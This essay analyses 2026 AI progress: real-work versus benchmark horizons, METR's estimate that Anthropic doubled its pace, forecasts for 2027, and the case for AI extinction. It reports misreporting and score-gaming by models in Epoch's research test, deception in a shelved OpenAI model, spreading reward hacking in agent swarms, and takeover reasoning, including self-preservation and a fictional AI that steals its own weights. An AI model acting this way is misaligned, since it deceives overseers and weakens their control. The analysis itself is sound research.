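Naam's figure of twelve minutes is consistent with OpenAI's published rates, even though it sounds far too short for agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The calculation is the same as for GPT-5 and takes the geometric middle of each band, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, as the typical task length. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, so each doubling of length lowers them by 0.46. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and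 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's, but it is an extrapolation far below the two-hour minimum in the data.

Naam discusses three objections: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The problem with the index seriously affects the larger ratios. METR's November result for the best public models was 27 hours at 50% success. If the models' 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as in METR's original paper, it is 5.4 hours rather than 26.7, and the ratio of 133 falls to about 27. The ratio of 33 changes less because it implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours (33 × 12 minutes), only a little above 5.4. This check is rough because METR's new tasks differ from the old ones.

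Anthropic's agents may well do better at real work than OpenAI's or Google's, but outsiders can't tell. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detailed data than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision, so the 26% is not a success rate. Even if Anthropic's agents are better, that would not explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models at work with benchmark estimates for the same models.

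Impossible tasks could explain much more. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that turn out not to exist, or for an experiment based on a mistaken idea. Nobody could complete such a task, so it counts against the agent unfairly. If one in five delegated tasks were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the others would be 57.5% and about 44%. The 80% horizon on the fitted curve would then rise from 16 to 44 minutes, cutting the ratio from 33 to about 12.

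The two sides also measure time differently. METR's times are for people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, who know their projects well, a two-hour task at OpenAI involves more work than one at METR. Someone who knows the project might be two or three times as fast. Together with the allowance for impossible tasks, this would reduce the gap to a factor of four to six.

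Both adjustments are fairly generous guesses. Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can reliably do in real work, but the factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 30.

### Further behind, or falling further behind?

A large gap can mean a short delay. If horizons for real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months. A fourfold gap is about seven months. The delay becomes much longer if horizons for real work also grow more slowly. Naam argues that they do, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

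OpenAI's published rates support him at 80% success but much less so at 50%. Fitting the March figures in the same way as the October ones gives:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These estimates are rough because only two points determine each curve and the mix of tasks changed. The real-work horizon at 50% success more than doubled in seven months, growing somewhat more slowly than METR's, while the horizon at 80% success barely changed.

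Part of the difference may come from the method. Success rates improved proportionally more on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on shorter ones, and better results on long tasks can lower an 80% horizon, as they can in METR's data. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would show whether reliability really improved so little.

The two rows give very different forecasts. Agents would reach month-long tasks in about two and a half years at the 50% rate, around the spring of 2029, but would take more than 14 years at the 80% rate. Seven months of data cannot support either date. Which row matters more depends on how serious the consequences of a failed attempt are.

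Some older evidence suggests that language models are improving at messy work about as quickly as at tidy work, though from a lower starting point. In METR's original paper, success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks. But METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 out of 16 for messiness, higher than any task in that paper, so the finding may not extend to much messier work.

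### Do programmers get more done?

Another approach is to measure whether people get more done with AI, rather than how often an agent succeeds. METR ran the best-known trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

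That result is now out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a follow-up published in February 2026 suggested that more recent models speed developers up meaningfully. METR also concluded that this type of trial had become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or left out certain tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

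Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a large part of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI halves the time for six of them and makes no difference to the other four, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, or 30%. If the developer withholds four of the six tasks that AI speeds up, the measured total falls from 12 hours to 10, or 17%. Many developers now also run agents on several tasks at once. Each task may take as long as before while the developer finishes three times as many, so timing individual tasks no longer measures productivity.

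In the autumn, METR tried a different design, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone worked on the same task, making a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because METR chose the task, nobody could hold back the work that AI helps with most. But this was a pilot with a single task, and a script's speed is very easy to check. It also compared two models, so it cannot show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

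AI can save time without producing much more useful work. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more worthwhile work gets done). For example, an agent may let a researcher draw ten charts in the time one used to take. If the researcher needed only one chart, speed has risen tenfold but value has risen much less.

Checking can also use up the time saved. On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others, and more corrections followed later that month. A formal proof can spare people most of this checking, but there is no equivalent for a marketing plan or a research proposal.

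Despite these failures, OpenAI's staff seem to find agents valuable. The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people in which the typical respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and people who build agents may value them more than most people do. But agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks can still be very useful to someone who knows which tasks to give them.

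### Telling a lasting limit from a shrinking one

In the spring of 2025, the best AI agents could not reliably do even a remote assistant's routine computer work. One conclusion people drew was that improvements on benchmarks would take much longer to carry over to ordinary work than the charts implied. Another was that agents built on language models would never manage long tasks, because their mistakes would accumulate.

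The first conclusion has held up fairly well. About a year and a half after Ho wrote about emails, OpenAI's agents still failed 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that expert users chose to give them.

The evidence so far counts against the second claim, that longer tasks run into a fixed barrier. If they did, success on them should have improved more slowly than success on shorter ones. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Better delegation may explain some of this, but METR's time horizons, measured on fixed tasks, have also lengthened. Mistakes do accumulate, but agents now make fewer of them or recover from more of them.

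To tell whether a low score reflects a lasting limit or a temporary one, researchers need to test at least two generations of models on the same tasks and mark them to the same standard. It also helps to know whether developers trained for that kind of task. An improvement without special training is more likely to carry over to other work, and a failure that persists despite years of deliberate effort is better evidence of a real barrier.

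By these standards, models are getting better at long tasks, at least where a 50% success rate is good enough. Their ability to do real work with high reliability may be improving much more slowly. Their judgement has improved over one year on one task, which is too little evidence to establish a trend. Learning on the job is even harder to assess, because most benchmarks start every task afresh, so agents can't benefit from experience.

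METR could test whether judgement improves along with performance on checkable work by repeating its evaluation-design task with the same scorers in late 2027. At the current rate, time horizons on checkable work will have grown about tenfold by then. If METR's researchers want to use some of the new designs, poor judgement will look like a weakness that better models overcome. If the designs are still borderline, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence that progress on checkable work does not carry over to judgement.

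## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

At METR's current doubling rate, AI systems would reach year-long tasks in late 2028. The shortest forecasts put AI that outdoes the best human researchers in 2027 because they assume a feedback loop, in which each model speeds up the work of building the next by more than the one before it did. Hubinger's fear of superintelligence within a decade rests on this loop. Without it, extinction by 2030 would need some other cause of very rapid progress.

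### The steps of the loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can help with all four, but the best evidence concerns writing the code that experiments need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

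Faster coding allows more experiments. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But experiments also need chips, and a company can't run ten times as many on the same chips just because the code is ready sooner. AI can ease this shortage by reducing the computing each experiment needs. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is only one test, and there will be much less room to speed up code that engineers have already tuned for years.

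More experiments lead to better methods only if somebody chooses worthwhile experiments and interprets the results correctly, which takes judgement that models have been slow to acquire. The easiest discoveries also tend to come first, so later ones take more work. Once a company has a better method, it still has to use it to train a new model before that model can help.

AI can therefore speed up AI research and still improve more and more slowly. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also lets a company do twice as much research a month, the next doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If it lets the company do only 1.2 times as much, the next takes 1.25 times as long.

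| Effect of each doubling on monthly research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 6 months | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 times as much | 6 months | 7.5 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 14.6 |

AI speeds up research in both rows, but only the first leads to an explosion. Evidence that AI is helping researchers therefore does not show which row describes our situation.

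### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose AI makes 60% of a 100-day project ten times as fast. That part shrinks from 60 days to 6 and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5 times.

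By this formula, an eightfold speed-up in coding would double the pace of research only if coding had been at least 57% of the work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that the extra code was as good as the old.

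People who expect an explosion reply that s is not fixed. The ceiling rises as AI takes over more kinds of work, even if AI gets no faster at each kind.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed-up | Ceiling, however fast AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

This reply works for judgement, if models acquire it, but less well for waiting, because an AI researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish just as a person does. Forecasters disagree about the extent to which more or faster labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by picking experiments more carefully. A common assumption is a Cobb–Douglas formula, which multiplies powers of labour and compute. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute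 fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour then makes progress ten times as fast, and adding more labour can speed it up without limit. The next table compares this with the bottleneck formula, assuming 30% of research time is spent waiting for experiments.

| Speed-up of labour | Progress with a bottleneck (s = 0.7) | Progress under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
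| 12 times | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 times | 32 times |

Anthropic's staff say they get a roughly twelvefold gain from AI today. Up to that point, the two formulas are hard to tell apart because research progress is so hard to measure precisely. Beyond it, one formula leads to a plateau and the other leads to explosive growth.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

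On 5 November 2026, METR published the best outside evidence on this question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time workers inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

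METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the team agreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With all developers' models included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's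 earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after, could explain the data from public models alone. The internal models rule out that explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If that account is right, part of the apparent doubling was a one-off gain.

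Readers can't check much more than this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Its redactions cover most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

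METR's conclusion still has some value despite the redactions, because its staff saw the hidden evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's private figures also support it. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate if one reads "2" strictly, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

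Faster AI development is not in itself a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but had more trouble ruling out other explanations. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much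 AI had contributed.

To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the reasoning step by step. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

- A model's ability comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
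- Methods come from labour and from experiments. Under the square-root rule, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up grows over time. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about 10.

This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence. The staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it very little weight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood's analyst thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even fourfold. If staff overestimated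 their gains then, they may well have done so again in October.

More chips for experiments could explain much of the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but researchers use separate compute to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the likely growth in research compute is included.

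How to count those chips is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic may have bought them because AI made its researchers more productive. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because software can improve itself within weeks, while adding chips takes money, factories and electricity. If half the acceleration depends on chips, the feedback loop is limited by how fast the company can obtain them.

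A more basic doubt is whether AI caused Anthropic's speed-up at all. Nostalgebraist suspects it came from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic's appears in the ordinary Epoch index, which doesn't include internal models. If AI had caused a further acceleration beyond the one from reasoning models, the industry's leading edge might now be moving at four times its original pace, but it isn't.

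METR accepts part of this, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It claims that those causes have since faded and that AI now sustains the pace. The index can't confirm that, because a steady trend would look the same whatever the cause. The doubling has good support, but the 80% is an informed guess that outsiders can't test because METR's reasons are redacted.

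### From twice as fast to a superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to bring its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up its own development by a factor of 1.7. That fits METR's two estimates, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. They concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

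Most of their methods agree on the year:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that each point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
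| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's main model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is limited evidence, because they share underlying data. Several depend on METR's estimate and others on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so an error in either would change more than one row. Davidson's model assumes the explosion that the exercise is meant to predict. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they would underestimate the pace of progress if the feedback loop is strong. The February date moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

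Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the main model had implied a chance of under 4% that the speed-up would reach at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues admit this and list possible reasons why the model failed. Another possibility is that the speed-up was smaller than 1.7. Suppose the earlier 4% was reasonable, and that an assessment like METR's would point to a speed-up of at least 1.7 60% of the time when there was one and 10% of the time when there wasn't. The probability of such a speed-up then rises from 4% to 20%. The project got the February date by keeping only the runs that match 1.7, which treats the estimate as certain.

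The conclusion varies a lot across METR's own range for that number. If Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI's contribution is only a factor of about 1.2. That would fall within the range Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, which Mowshowitz gives as 1.15 to 1.3. If the pace is three times the old rate, AI's contribution is a factor of about 2.4, and even the 2027 dates may be too late. METR's report is a good reason to take 2027 seriously as a date for automated research, but calling it the most likely date would take more evidence.

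### When agents do the research alone

Two experiments in 2026 asked whether AI could carry out a research project without people, and in both it did badly.

Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to running one chip for 125 days, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes.

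GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch's figure fell to 15% after it accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by luck, the best will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out.

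The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Carrying out the idea was therefore difficult even for models that probably knew it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a broader kind of research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

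The agents began with sensible ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software failed in nearly all the same ways.

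Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Epoch tested the models against only one invention. The models were also older than those Anthropic had internally by October. Still, the models had the same difficulty in both experiments, and they don't appear to have come close to succeeding in either.

They don't contradict METR, which also found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. A researcher who knows which ideas are worth testing can work much faster with an agent that does the engineering, even if the agent would waste six days working alone. In the bottleneck formula, k can be large for the work AI does while people still do the rest. The forecasts for 2027 require the share done by people to almost vanish within about a year. Anthropic's researchers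 told METR of "signs of life" in this direction, but the public evidence is thin.

### What 2027 could settle

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil argued for a slower timeline. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote about compute bottlenecks, which Chan and colleagues list among the factors that could dampen an acceleration. If compute is the bottleneck, a company with a million excellent AI researchers would still be limited by its supply of chips.

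METR provides some evidence against this, having found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. In the example with s = 0.7, a twelvefold speed-up of labour brings progress to 84% of its ceiling, so a tight limit should have begun to show. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a company that is buying chips quickly may not notice a limit until it can't buy them fast enough.

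Erdil's estimate of a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert within about two years would justify a great deal of preparation, even to someone who thinks it probably won't happen. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of a similar event happening a year sooner. Its near-term probability is therefore about two or three times Erdil's, and their most likely dates differ by more than a decade.

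Several observations in 2027 would help to decide between them:

| What to watch | If the loop is compounding | If bottlenecks hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, which dprkay reads as rising about 29 points a year | Rises by much more than 29 points by October 2027 | Rises by about 29 points or fewer |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test, repeated with new papers | Authors accept some of the agents' work | Authors still reject it for poor judgement |
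| Epoch's test, repeated with an invention the models have not seen | Agents match the human method | Agents still get a small part of the gain |
| Compute for experiments | Progress speeds up even where compute grows no faster | Progress speeds up only where compute does |
| Research staff | Companies stop competing for human researchers | Companies keep hiring them at high pay |

The repeated tests would be the most useful, because outsiders can run them and they target the work that people still do. The index is easier to follow but may become unreliable, since Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the figures in the last two rows, including headcount, how they divide their compute, and how much of their research budget goes to compute rather than people. Governments could collect these figures confidentially if companies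 won't publish them.

The deadline is also a good test. Suppose a reader is evenly split between two views, one giving a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and the other giving it 10%. If none arrives that year, the reader's confidence in the slower view should rise from 50% to 75%, a far larger change than a decade without a catastrophe would justify. However, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Amodei called for such a slowdown in September 2026, and if the companies carry one out, a missed deadline would be much weaker evidence about the strength of the loop.

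## From a capable model to a catastrophe

Suppose the faster forecasts are right, and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, followed soon by AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. For extinction to follow, these systems would still have to pursue goals their makers did not intend and have the means to act on them, and people would have to fail to stop them.

The best-known argument that all of this would happen is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They warn about a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. No existing system worries them, as *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out. They don't say when a superintelligence will be built, so the book offers little support for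 a deadline of 2030. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

A review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, counts five premises in the book, two of which it mostly assumes. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complains of premises that the book does not fully explain. Some of the five overlap, and together they make four steps:

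- A superintelligent AI will pursue long-term goals, because nobody can soon build one that only answers questions.
- Its goals will almost surely be ones that kill us as a side effect.
- It will be able to kill us all.
- Nobody will stop it, because every existing plan would fail and waiting for clearer warnings would be a mistake.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Even if the argument for this risk came from the industry, its premises could still be true.

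### Would it have goals of its own?

A system can pursue a goal without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, so it behaves as if it wants to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects in an unpredictable world must similarly steer towards one result whatever gets in the way. For such a system, a person who tries to switch it off or change its goal is another obstacle. Even without a fear of death, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running.

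In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker objected that fears of this kind confuse intelligence with motivation, since skill at solving problems doesn't bring a wish to dominate anyone. His objection works well against films about vengeful robots but less well against MIRI's argument, which doesn't require such a wish. The Argument raises a harder problem, which is that most people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that might be superintelligent at answering questions honestly and have no other aims. Their book does little to show that nobody could build such a system.

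But companies are now building agents, because customers will pay for systems that complete whole projects. So even if superintelligence doesn't require long-term goals, developers may give it some anyway. There is much less evidence, though, that today's agents have goals that outlast a task. An agent that works on a piece of software for three days pursues that goal for three days, and the next agent starts afresh. A plan to take over the world would have to last through thousands of separate tasks, or pass from one copy of a model to another without anybody noticing.

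### Would they be the wrong goals?

Developers do not write goals into a model, and nobody can read its billions of parameters to learn what it would aim at in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced, and so gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served its purpose until supermarkets made both easy to get. MIRI expects training to produce similar substitutes for the goals developers intended. These substitutes would look fine in tests but become disastrous once the AI could do much more. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

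Kraus observes, however, that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes, and no company that had to turn the results into a useful and legal product. The Argument adds that developers have made some behaviour very reliable, since a chatbot asked for 2 + 2 will answer 4 every time. The Argument's reviewer was unsure both before and after reading the book whether anyone could shape an AI's goals well enough.

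Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no test of a weak AI can show what a strong one will do, because an AI that cannot take over has every reason to behave well, whatever its goals are. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains their comparison with space travel. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere before a spacecraft arrives, which seems to be why NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. With superintelligence, developers would have to succeed on the first real attempt.

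Kraus thinks this assumes too clean a break between AI that is safe to study and AI that nobody can stop. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of models can help make the next one safe. But gradual gains in ability can produce sudden gains in danger. A plan to seize power would have many steps, and better reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure into likely success, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task.

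Kraus's main reason for optimism is that AI could speed up research on alignment itself. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. That goes too far, since researchers can reject many bad ideas. But models have been slowest to improve at work that is hard to check, and a method for controlling a superintelligence would be extremely hard to check.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A leading developer therefore tried to make a well-behaved model and failed, which supports a mild version of the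 premise. It doesn't show that the model had any lasting goal, let alone a lethal one. OpenAI also found the problem before release, although catching one bad model doesn't show how many others its tests would miss.

The other is a study that Sumer Vaid published in November, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents in total. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

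These agents were cutting corners on assigned work, which is much less serious than plotting against people. But their behaviour depended heavily on what other agents did, so a developer who tests each agent alone could badly underestimate how often a group will misbehave.

### Could it kill everyone?

MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. Each week they would do about 190 years' worth of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer experiments because they could plan and simulate so well. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own parameters, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

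In his review *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus presumes that machines will eventually become superintelligent, but doubts that they will try to take over any time soon. Even if they did, he writes, nobody has given a sophisticated explanation of how that would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He thinks those who predict it know nothing about how wars work and underestimate humanity. He found the book's account of extinction unconvincing but didn't dismiss the whole book, and he introduced his review with the words "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* similarly complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from.

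The usual reply is that a side can lose without being able to foresee how. Almost anyone can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat them, but a person who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. The lack of a convincing story about how an AI would win is therefore only weak evidence that no method exists. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The Argument compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to a cookie raid planned by five-year-olds, who can't guess which clues will give them away.

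This is right about methods, but in all three comparisons the stronger side has material resources as well as skill. Chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster who starts a queen ahead can beat the best programs. The modern army has shells, fuel and factories, and the parents own the house. A newly trained AI would own nothing and would run on chips and electricity that people control.

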